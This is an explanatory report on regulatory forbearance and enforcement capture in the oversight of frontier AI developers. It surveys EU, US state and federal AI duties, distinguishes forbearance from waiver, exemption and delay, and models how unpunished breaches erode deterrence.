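# Regulatory Forbearance and Enforcement Capture in the Oversight of AI Developers

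## Licence conditions for AI developers and how they are enforced

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to enforce a duty that it knows or suspects a firm is breaching, while the duty stays in force. Bank supervisors and data protection authorities often do this, frequently for good reasons, such as when the breach is trivial or the firm is already fixing it. But forbearance can also result from enforcement capture, in which regulated firms' influence shifts enforcement away from the public interest and towards their own, even if the written rules do not change. The problem now arises in artificial intelligence because governments have started to place safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. If a regulator lets enough breaches pass, such a duty can remain law without affecting what developers do.

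A licence condition is a duty that a developer must meet to gain or keep permission to train, deploy or operate a system. Other industries have had such conditions for decades. A company may run a nuclear reactor only within the limits of its licence, and it may sell a new medicine only after trials have satisfied the drug regulator. A licensed firm needs approval before it acts, and the regulator can withdraw that approval, whereas a firm under an ordinary legal duty can act first and the state must pursue it afterwards if it did something wrong. Hardly any of today's AI duties are licence conditions in this strict sense. Most are set by statute and a few by agreements with a single company. This section uses the term more loosely to include them, because they raise the same problem of what happens after a breach.

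Suppose that a "thirty-day condition" barred a developer from releasing a model until an outside evaluator had had access to it for thirty days. This example is invented, though some American proposals come fairly close to it. A breach would be easy to identify because anyone with the access log could count the days, whereas a duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low leaves room to argue about whether a breach has happened.

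### The steps of enforcement

Regulators rarely start with their heaviest penalty. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator settles most cases at the base, by persuasion, and moves up to harsher measures only when a firm fails to respond. The names and order of the steps vary between laws, but six are typical. Suppose the developer has given the evaluator twenty days instead of thirty and has announced a release date.

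1. An information request. The regulator demands the access log and the correspondence with the evaluator, by a deadline.
2. A warning. The regulator tells the developer in writing that twenty days is a breach and that a release on the announced date will have consequences.
3. A corrective order. The developer must hold the release until the evaluator has had the missing ten days. Unlike a warning, the order binds, and disobeying it is usually a further breach.
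4. A fine, either for the original breach or for each day that the developer defies the order.
5. Suspension. The developer loses its permission for a time and must halt the release, or take the model off the market, until it complies.
6. Revocation. The permission ends, and the developer has to apply from the start if it wants another.

Most laws allow the regulator to take these steps but do not require it to, so an official can decide to stop at any of them. Stopping becomes more tempting as the steps become more severe. A letter takes an afternoon to write, but revoking the licence of a company whose model runs inside hospitals and banks means litigation, angry customers and probably a call from a minister.

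A corrective order can do a lot before a model is released but very little afterwards, when it can no longer give the evaluator ten more days before release. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, even a suspension will not get them back.

### Duties already in force

Neither the European Union nor the United States, at federal or state level, licenses frontier models as such. The main US federal instrument is an accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" that month but did not promise legislation,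 according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

China comes closest to licensing AI developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of swaying public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, and the filing works in practice much like a permit. The rule does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, even if they are far more capable.

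Three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Stricter state bills failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the state measures that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

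The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers. The meaning of "serious incident" is partly open to interpretation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* interprets the provision using its purpose and context as well as its wording, and cites guidelines under which a serious cybersecurity breach can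 concern either the model or its physical infrastructure.

The duties began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to take corrective measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recall is the most severe measure because there is no licence to revoke. The Act also contains something close to a waiver. A provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Act thus defines the ground for this exemption and who grants it, but nothing obliges the Commission to fine a provider that breaks the rules.

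California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days, but within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is small compared with the European ceiling, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, though penalties for multiple violations can add up.

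No regulator approves a developer's framework under SB 53, and the statute gives nobody an express power to waive it. Such a power would add little, because a developer may change its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. The attorney general may also decline to sue over a breach, in which case nobody else can collect the penalty.

Some duties bind only one company, such as those in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California over its corporate restructuring. A federal case from June 2026 shows how loose such arrangements can be. On 12 June the Department of Commerce invoked a rarely used export-control power to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.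 Private negotiations followed. Mythos 5 became available again to a set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

Five senators set out this history in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the administration. They asked for its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting such restrictions, and how it records model changes that officials demand informally. The government had at first kept its security concern secret; the concern was later explained as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The department may have been right to relent because Anthropic had fixed the flaw, or it may have given way to pressure. Outsiders cannot tell which without a public standard for lifting the order. The senators worried mostly that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, but the same secrecy would also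 hide a decision that was too lenient.

### Proposals for licensing and approval

The case for licensing predates all of these laws. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, argued that frontier models needed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and a way to secure compliance. Its options for compliance, from mildest to strongest, were self-certification against voluntary standards, penalties imposed by a supervisory authority, and a requirement that developers hold a licence to deploy a model and perhaps even to train it. The paper listed regulatory capture among the risks of its proposal.

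In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation, a strong form of licensing. The government licenses a product only after the developer has completed a required minimum of experiments. They doubted that the approach used for drugs would transfer easily to AI. An AI model is a less definite product than a drug because it changes with every update and every tool a customer connects to it. Regulators also have little basis for estimating the probability of harms, a failure in one place may spread, and many companies may help build and run one system.

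Despite these serious difficulties, approval regulation has an important advantage in dealing with forbearance. If the regulator does nothing, the model stays off the market, whereas under SB 53 the developer can carry on. A captured agency would have to actively approve the model and sign the decision. This advantage covers only the first decision, however. Once the model is released, enforcing any continuing condition, such as monitoring or incident reporting, again depends on somebody choosing to act.

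ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, would require permission earlier. Under its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024), a developer would need a licence before a large training run, and would have to describe in advance the capabilities it expected and the safety and shutdown measures it had ready. ControlAI and Anderljung and colleagues argue for a kind of regime, while Carpenter and Ezell ask whether one would suit AI at all. None of the three works is close to a draft law, and they barely cover who could excuse a licence-holder from a condition, or on what grounds. A regulator that grants licences can usually vary them too, unless a statute forbids it, so this omission would tend to leave that power with the regulator.

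The bill in Congress most like a licensing law is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would set up an evaluation programme within 90 days, and nobody could deploy a system trained with more than 10^26 operations without complying with it. The penalty would be $1 million a day. The summary describes no waiver for individual developers, but the whole programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

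The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would regulate mainly through audits. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), so licences would go to auditors rather than to AI models. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, but only if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even without a waiver power, a lenient secretary could avoid restricting a developer by never finding that a risk was imminent.

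Two measures resemble the thirty-day condition more closely. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to covered models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding contrasts this voluntary arrangement with Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act of July 2026, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before a model goes on the market. The bill requires neither government approval nor any fix, so a developer could release its model on day 22 whatever the agency had found. Officials would therefore have no approval to sell or give away, but they might still overlook a developer's failure to give access on time.

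In September, Warner then joined Brian Schatz and Andy Kim on another bill, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before public release, according to Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026), written after the senators had tried to force a vote on the bill. Grube's short description does not mention approval or any official who could excuse a developer from sharing.

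Frontier developers have also made proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for published risk reports and independent evaluation on top of what California and New York already required. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, and the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The speed limit might require developers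 to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

This outline would give the state the power to block a developer, which SB 53 does not. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think it is still too weak, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI outright. InfoCom reports that Amodei argues for legislation because a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. A binding rule addresses that risk only if a company cannot get out of the rule by asking an official. Neither InfoCom nor Common Dreams describes a power to shorten the wait or lift a block. Anyone drafting a statute from the outline would have to decide whether such a power should exist, who would hold it, and what a developer would have to show.

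## What forbearance is, and how it differs from waiver, exemption and delay

When a developer breaks a safety condition and faces no penalty, the regulator may have excused the breach, changed the rule, delayed the rule's start date, or failed to notice. These cases look the same to an outsider because the model is on sale in all of them, but they differ in law and call for different remedies. More inspectors would help a regulator that misses breaches but would do little about one that sees them and doesn't act on them.

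A regulator can forbear only if it has the power to respond to the breach, but it does not have to announce that it is doing so. An official who sees in the access log that the evaluator had twenty days instead of thirty, and closes the file, has forborne even if she records nothing. A mild first measure, such as a warning letter, is enforcement if the regulator intends to go further when the developer ignores it, although that intention is hard to believe after several letters about the same breach.

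### Four tests

Four questions separate forbearance from the things it resembles:

1. Does the duty still bind the firm?
2. Does the regulator know of a breach, or at least suspect one?
3. Is there a record of the decision?
4. Can the regulator later penalise the firm for what it did while the decision stood?

| | Duty still binds? | Regulator knows? | Record? | Later penalty possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
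| Forbearance | Yes | Yes, or suspects | Sometimes | Usually |
| Waiver | Usually not for this firm | Usually, because the firm asks | Normally | Normally not |
| Exemption | Not for this class | No breach to know of | Yes, in the rule | No |
| Formal amendment | Only in its new form | No breach of the new rule | Yes | No |
| Postponed start date | Not yet | No breach possible yet | Yes | No |
| Failure to detect | Yes | No | No decision to record | Yes, if the breach comes to light in time |

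A waiver usually lifts the duty itself, but a regulator can also waive the penalty after a breach. The firm has then broken a rule that bound it, just as under forbearance. The two differ on the fourth test, because a regulator normally cannot reverse the waiver but can still penalise a breach if it has only held back from enforcement. Some decisions fall in between. Staff at the US securities regulator issue "no-action letters", which tell a firm that they will not recommend enforcement over a planned transaction. Such a letter reassures the firm but does not bind the commissioners, so it is closer to forbearance.

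The second test is the easiest to manipulate, because a regulator that stops inspecting will soon know of no breaches, so suspected breaches must count too. The third test largely determines whether outsiders can check the decision. It does not determine whether the decision is forbearance, since an agency can forbear with or without announcing it.

A postponed start date is the clearest case of delay, because no one can breach a duty before it takes effect. The first year of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models was more unusual. The duties bound providers, but the Commission could not choose to forbear because it did not yet have the power to enforce them.

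### Powers to switch off a statutory duty

In American law, "forbearance" has a second meaning that is nearly the opposite of the first. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reclassified broadband providers as common carriers, which subjected them to a range of statutory duties. It announced at the same time that it would "forbear from" many of those duties, using a provision of the Communications Act that lets it remove the legal force of parts of the Act. The legal scholar Daniel Deacon examines and defends this kind of power in *Administrative Forbearance* (2016).

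Under the four tests, the FCC's decision was an exemption. The duties it lifted no longer bound broadband providers, the decision was public, and a provider that ignored those duties was not in breach. This report therefore uses "statutory forbearance authority" for the formal power that Deacon describes, and "forbearance" alone for not enforcing a duty that still applies.

Deacon also distinguishes statutory forbearance authority from waivers and variances. Agencies have traditionally waived their own regulations, although some statutes let them waive a statutory requirement in exceptional cases, often for national security. A variance makes a requirement stricter or looser for one party. Both usually depend on facts about a particular firm. With statutory forbearance authority, an agency lifts a requirement for every firm in a category, based on facts those firms share. When Congress amended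 the law on mobile phone services in 1993, for example, it applied a set of telephone-company duties to providers by default, such as filing their prices with the FCC, and let the FCC lift some of those duties by regulation.

Deacon thinks this is more accountable than quiet non-enforcement, mainly because the agency has to propose a rule, take public comments, answer the serious objections and publish its reasons, as it had in every use he examined. Courts can then review the result, whereas they mostly refuse to review decisions not to enforce. Officials can also estimate the costs and benefits of one published rule much more easily than those of a hundred separate decisions to drop a case. (When Deacon wrote, the White House office that reviews costs and benefits did not cover independent agencies like the FCC. An executive order extended its reviews to them in February 2025.) And because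 Congress has expressly granted the power, an agency that uses it is harder to accuse of ignoring the law.

He also argues, on capture, that if Congress sets a strict default and lets the agency depart from it, whoever wants leniency has the burden of acting. A firm that wants relief must persuade the agency to propose it in public. Under a vague statute that tells the agency to regulate "in the public interest", the same firm only needs the agency to do nothing.

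Critics mostly worry about power and favouritism. Philip Hamburger, a legal historian, called an agency's power to nullify statutory requirements "astonishing even by administrative standards", and Richard Epstein warned that "government by waiver" invites officials to reward their friends. There is also a constitutional problem. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items and tax benefits after signing them, because this amounted to repealing parts of a statute without Congress. Deacon answers that when Congress passes a duty together with a power to lift it, an agency that lifts the duty is carrying out the statute. This seems logically right, but he concedes that a broad reading of *Clinton* could still endanger such powers. He also discloses that he once represented telecommunications carriers in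 some of the FCC proceedings he discusses.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument works only if agencies use the formal power in place of quiet non-enforcement. Deacon acknowledges that he is assuming this happens in at least some cases. Agencies have reasons to prefer the formal route, because a published rule is more likely to survive a change of administration and, unlike non-enforcement, stops private parties from suing over the duty. But he accepts that an agency hoping to avoid scrutiny has the opposite incentive, and a captured agency is likely to want to avoid scrutiny. Preventing private suits is also a weak reason under SB 53, where only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

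David Barron and Todd Rakoff had defended the same family of powers three years earlier, in *In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013). They separated "little waiver", which covers exceptional individual cases, from "big waiver", which lets an agency set aside central parts of a statute. They defended big waiver on largely political grounds. A divided Congress that cannot agree on a permanent rule may still agree on a first draft that an agency can later undo. They also read *Clinton* narrowly, treating the law in that case as extreme because it gave the president only five days after signing a bill to cancel an item, which was too short for expertise or changed circumstances to play any part.

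The argument has some force for AI, where a legislature might write a threshold such as 10^26 operations into law and find it obsolete two years later. The EU lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk, which is a little waiver in their terms. A big waiver would let the regulator lift, say, the testing duty for every provider. The danger is that legislators vote for a tough-looking condition because they expect the agency to remove it. Deacon replies that voters can punish legislators for delegating badly, as they can for any other bad law. That asks a lot of voters, since most will never hear that the agency has lifted a requirement.

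### Ordinary reasons for forbearance

Most forbearance has an ordinary explanation, usually scarce resources. Adam Cox and Cristina Rodríguez have pointed out that American immigration law makes far more people deportable than the government could ever remove, so officials have to choose, and their choices amount to a policy. An AI regulator with a few dozen technical staff would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If scarce resources are the reason for forbearance, one would expect the regulator to drop minor breaches and pursue serious ones. A regulator that fines small developers for late paperwork but takes no action when the largest developer skips its testing has some other reason.

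A second reason is that the rule fits the case badly. Legislatures write rules in advance and in general terms, so a rule will eventually cover conduct unrelated to its purpose. If the thirty-day condition applied to every new version of a model, it would cover one that only corrected a spelling error in the interface, and no sensible regulator would hold up that release. But if the same problem recurs every month, that is a reason to create an exemption, which everyone can read and rely on. A regulator that forbears for years instead keeps discretion it doesn't need.

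Regulators also hold back when a rule is about to change, since it makes little sense to force a company to build a compliance system that it will soon scrap. This reason depends on the change arriving, and it weakens with each month that passes. An agency can also abuse it by using non-enforcement to get a change that it could not make lawfully. After courts struck down the George W. Bush administration's attempts to loosen the rules for coal-fired power plants, critics accused it of reaching much the same result by not enforcing them.

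### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule went through delay, forbearance and repeal in less than two years. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips. It also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, so it would have imposed a licence condition on some frontier developers.

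The rule took effect on publication but postponed most of exporters' duties for 120 days, until 15 May, and some for a full year, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Some of the new licence exceptions applied immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them.

On 13 May, two days before the main duties began, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. In a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Despite the title, the department had not yet rescinded the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and a replacement rule later,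 but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that it gave no timetable for the replacement. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later considered whether the law on submitting new rules to Congress applied to the press release. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), listed the non-enforcement and the planned rescission separately.

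The period that followed meets the definition of forbearance, with one complication:

- The duty still bound exporters. A year later the law firm Pillsbury was still advising clients that the rule remained "codified and legally in effect".
- BIS could not have known of a breach on 13 May, because nobody yet had to comply. It must have expected breaches from 15 May onwards, since letting companies carry on without the new licences was the purpose of the instruction. With enforcement staff standing down, though, nobody had much reason to count them.
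- There was a public record with reasons, but it set no end date and no conditions.
- BIS could in principle have changed its mind about past exports. Pillsbury pointed to the five-year limitation period for export violations, while noting that companies could argue that they had relied on the press release.

The replacement took much longer than the announcement had suggested. In late February 2026 the government sent out a draft for internal review. Under the draft, shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would face lighter checks, while clusters of 200,000 or more would require direct negotiations between governments. The draft then disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Meanwhile, companies had to guess which parts of the old rule still applied, because some parts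 only restated earlier BIS guidance.

The forbearance ended on 19 November 2026, when an interim rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists two parts that survived: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an existing control on foreign-made products. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS stated in the new rule that nobody had ever enforced the Diffusion Rule. BIS's press release about the new rule (BIS, 2026) did not mention the rescission, so the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule got more publicity than the repeal.

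Deacon assumes only that agencies will sometimes take a formal route when they have one, and in this case BIS delayed taking it. BIS could have repealed its own rule at any time. The interim rule that eventually did so took effect on the day of publication, with public comments to follow, so procedure alone hardly explains the eighteen-month wait. BIS may have wanted to avoid a gap before the replacement was ready, or to keep the useful parts of the rule. Those are respectable reasons, but they would also have supported publishing a postponement with a date, which would have made exporters' obligations clear.

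The same interim rule shows how much the fourth test can matter. An October 2023 control barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not expressly cover renting computing time to a Chinese company from a data centre in, for example, Malaysia, and such rentals became a large business. In November 2026 BIS took the position that the 2023 control had prohibited the practice all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about these past arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS was forbearing if it believed in 2024 that the rentals were illegal and let them continue. If it thought they were lawful and later changed its reading, it did not forbear but applied a new interpretation retroactively. The companies could not tell which had happened, because BIS had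 left no record of a decision either way.

### The Rytr order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took formal action against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews from very little input. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of them. Rytr settled, and a final order that December barred it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, arguing that a tool does not become illegal because some customers might use it to deceive.

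On 22 December 2025 the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, reopened the order and set it aside. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for a review of past FTC orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The commission concluded that this order was such a burden, and that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation.

The FTC's decision to set aside its order against Rytr was not forbearance, because the order no longer binds the company and the FTC cannot use it to penalise anything Rytr has done since. The FTC also published the decision with its reasons. The decision did not excuse a breach of the order, as the FTC had not accused Rytr of one. A future commission could still act against Rytr under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it would have to bring a new case.

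The decision is harder to classify as either waiver or repeal, because Rytr was the only company under the order and releasing it also abolished the duty. The same would be true of other duties that bind a single developer, such as those in OpenAI's agreement with California. Whether the FTC was right about Rytr is a separate question, on which the commissioners of 2024 and 2025 disagreed. But both sets of reasons are public, so critics can dispute them in detail, which they can't do when an official quietly closes a file.

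### The thirty-day condition in each category

Suppose again that a developer gives its evaluator twenty days of access and then releases the model.

Under forbearance, the regulator has the access log, knows that ten days are missing and does nothing. The developer is still in breach, so a new head of the agency could fine it next year if the limitation period has not run out.

For a waiver, the developer asks before release to be excused from the last ten of the required thirty days, perhaps because the evaluator has finished early. The regulator agrees in writing, for this model only. The release is lawful and the new head of the agency cannot punish it, but the developer's next model needs the full thirty days. The standards on granting waivers should set out what the developer has to show to get one.

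An exemption might cover every model that differs only slightly from one an evaluator has already examined. A developer can rely on the exemption without asking anybody, but if it is wrong that its model qualifies, it has broken the condition.

If the legislature amends the condition from thirty days to twenty, the release is lawful for this developer and all its competitors. A developer that gave only twenty days before the change has still broken the old rule, unless the amendment also forgives earlier breaches. A regulator with statutory forbearance authority could go further and lift the condition for all developers, for instance because automated evaluations now take a week, but it would first have to publish a proposal and respond to objections.

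Suppose the condition starts on 1 January and the developer releases its model on 15 December. There is no breach, because there is no duty yet. If the regulator formally moves the start date to July, a release in March is not a breach either. If the regulator keeps the January start date but announces that it will not enforce the condition before July, the March release is a breach, and the developer is relying on the regulator to keep its word.

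Finally, the developer may report thirty days when the log records twenty, and the regulator may never ask for the log. That is a failure to detect, which better inspection might fix. It becomes forbearance if the evaluator complains to the regulator and the regulator, now with good reason to suspect a breach, decides not to act.

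## How an unenforced condition stops changing behaviour

Economists usually analyse law enforcement with a comparison that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime. A firm obeys a rule when breaking it would, on average, cost more than it would earn. For a developer deciding whether to keep to the thirty-day condition, the comparison depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the regulator detects a breach
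- *q*, the chance that the regulator acts on a breach it has detected
- *S*, the developer's loss if the regulator acts
- *G*, the developer's gain from the breach

The developer complies when p × q × S is at least G, where p is the chance that a violation is detected, q is the chance that the regulator penalises a detected violation, S is the size of the penalty, and G is what the developer gains from the violation. Forbearance lowers q. An agency can raise p by hiring inspectors, and a legislature can raise S, but neither will make much difference if q is close to zero.

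Suppose a developer would earn an extra $50 million by releasing its model ten days early, a suspension would cost it $500 million, and the regulator detects half of all breaches. If q is the probability that a detected breach leads to a suspension, the expected loss is 0.5 × q × $500 million, which equals the gain when q is 0.2. So the regulator can leave four out of five detected breaches unpunished and still deter this developer, provided the developer can't predict which ones.

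If the heaviest penalty were a $1 million fine, even the most diligent enforcement would not deter the developer. With p and q both at 1, the developer would lose $1 million and gain $50 million, so the fine would in effect be a fee for releasing early. SB 53 also caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million.

Making S much larger may not solve the problem, because q tends to fall as S rises. Officials hesitate most over the heaviest penalties, and a developer may reasonably conclude that the regulator will never use them. If a suspension cost $5 billion, a q of 0.02 would be enough on paper, but the actual q might be lower.

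### Learning from ignored breaches

A developer doesn't know q and has to estimate it from what the regulator does. A simple model describes the developer's belief about q with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters behave like counts of the times the regulator has acted and the times it hasn't. The average estimate of q is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. Suppose developers start with Beta(2,1), so they expect a new regulator to act on two-thirds of the breaches it detects. Each breach it visibly ignores adds one to the second parameter, so after n ignored breaches the estimate is 2/(3+n).

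| Ignored breaches | Estimated q | Expected loss from a breach | Does a developer with $50 million to gain comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | $167 million | Yes |
| 3 | 0.33 | $83 million | Yes |
| 7 | 0.20 | $50 million | Yes, just |
| 8 | 0.18 | $45 million | No |
| 20 | 0.09 | $22 million | No |

The estimate falls below 0.2 at the eighth ignored breach. Some developers breach earlier because they have more to gain. A developer with $200 million to gain breaches from the start, because deterring it would take a q of 0.8. After the regulator ignores one breach, the estimate is 0.5, too low to deter a developer with $150 million to gain. After three ignored breaches, a developer with $100 million to gain also stops complying. By the eighth, the condition no longer deters a developer with $50 million to gain, even though that developer's costs and profits have not changed.

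Recovery is slower the longer the regulator waits. If it ignores eight breaches and acts on the ninth, the estimate rises to 3/12, or 0.25, and that one case repairs the damage. After twenty ignored breaches, three enforcement actions in a row raise the estimate only to 5/26, or 0.19. The regulator needs a fourth to reach 6/27, or 0.22, which against frontier developers could mean four lawsuits.

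The arithmetic gives old and new evidence the same weight. If developers suspect that the regulator is changing, for instance because it has a new head, they will give more weight to recent cases. The regulator could then undo years of leniency more quickly, but the effect of a past crackdown would also wear off sooner.

A reasoned, published waiver need not lower the estimate. If the regulator excuses a developer from the last ten days because the evaluator has finished its tests, no breach has occurred, so rivals learn nothing about how the regulator treats breaches. They learn that developers can get relief when the evaluator finishes early and, by implication, not while it is still working. If the regulator had quietly closed the file instead, rivals would have seen only an early release without a penalty. The published reasons must also distinguish one case from another. If the regulator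 grants every request and cites "innovation" each time, the condition will bind only developers that don't request a waiver.

### Fines on American paper mills

Firms seem to learn from what happens to other firms. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the data include violations that no inspector found. There were 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. Only eight of the 23 state and federal authorities in the sample imposed any.

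The study estimated how likely each mill was to violate its limits in the year after a fine on any mill in the same state, compared with other years. It controlled for factors including inspections, mill size, season and the state of the industry. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Nearly all of this reduction came from the regulator's reputation, which affected every mill. The fined mill's own extra response was too small to distinguish from zero. In the second year, the estimated reputation effect shrank to 27 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

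Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect, which suggests that warning letters alone may do little to change behaviour. In a follow-up, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward also found that many mills already within their limits cut their discharges further when a regulator fined someone else.

The large estimate rests on only two dozen fines, which regulators did not hand out at random. If fines tend to follow a bad spell, violations might have fallen afterwards anyway. The timing reduces this concern, because a mill's unusually bad spells ended within about three months, while a fine came on average more than five months after the violation. Mills could also have lied in their reports, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reported discharges changed when an inspector was present. They directly measured only the effect of a fine. Their model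 assumes that mills also lower their expectations of being punished when violations go unpunished, though the fading of the effect in the second year fits that assumption.

The basic finding that one firm's penalty deters others probably holds for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that all of them would quickly hear about a fine. But the two-thirds estimate doesn't transfer. A mill faces the same measurable limit every month and gains fairly little by exceeding it, so even a $48,000 fine could matter. A frontier developer may have thousands of times more to gain. It also releases a few major models a year, each in somewhat different circumstances, and its lawyers can usually explain why a rival's case was special.

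### The EPA's announcement in 2020

An agency can also lower q in one step by announcing that it will not enforce a rule, as BIS did with the Diffusion Rule. On 26 March 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it did not expect to penalise facilities for missing routine monitoring and reporting if it agreed that Covid-19 was the cause and they could document this on request. The head of the American Petroleum Institute had asked President Trump for such relief six days earlier, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. The policy ended on 31 August, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions About the Temporary COVID-19 Enforcement Policy*.

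Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared counties with many industrial sites that report toxic emissions to the EPA with counties that had fewer. The dividing line was six sites. They subtracted the change in air pollution after the announcement in the second group from the change in the first. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in traffic. Pollution in the counties with more sites rose by 11.8 percent relative to the others.

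The comparison assumes that pollution in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the announcement. Grist reported that it had broadly done so in the same weeks of 2017, 2018 and 2019. Referees at the first journal to consider the study objected that sick workers, rather than the policy, might have caused the increase. Persico then dropped every county that had reported Covid-19 cases before the announcement and got similar results. The EPA maintained that the research gave "no support" to the claim that its policy had raised pollution. It pointed to more than 460 civil cases it had begun between mid-March and the end of July.

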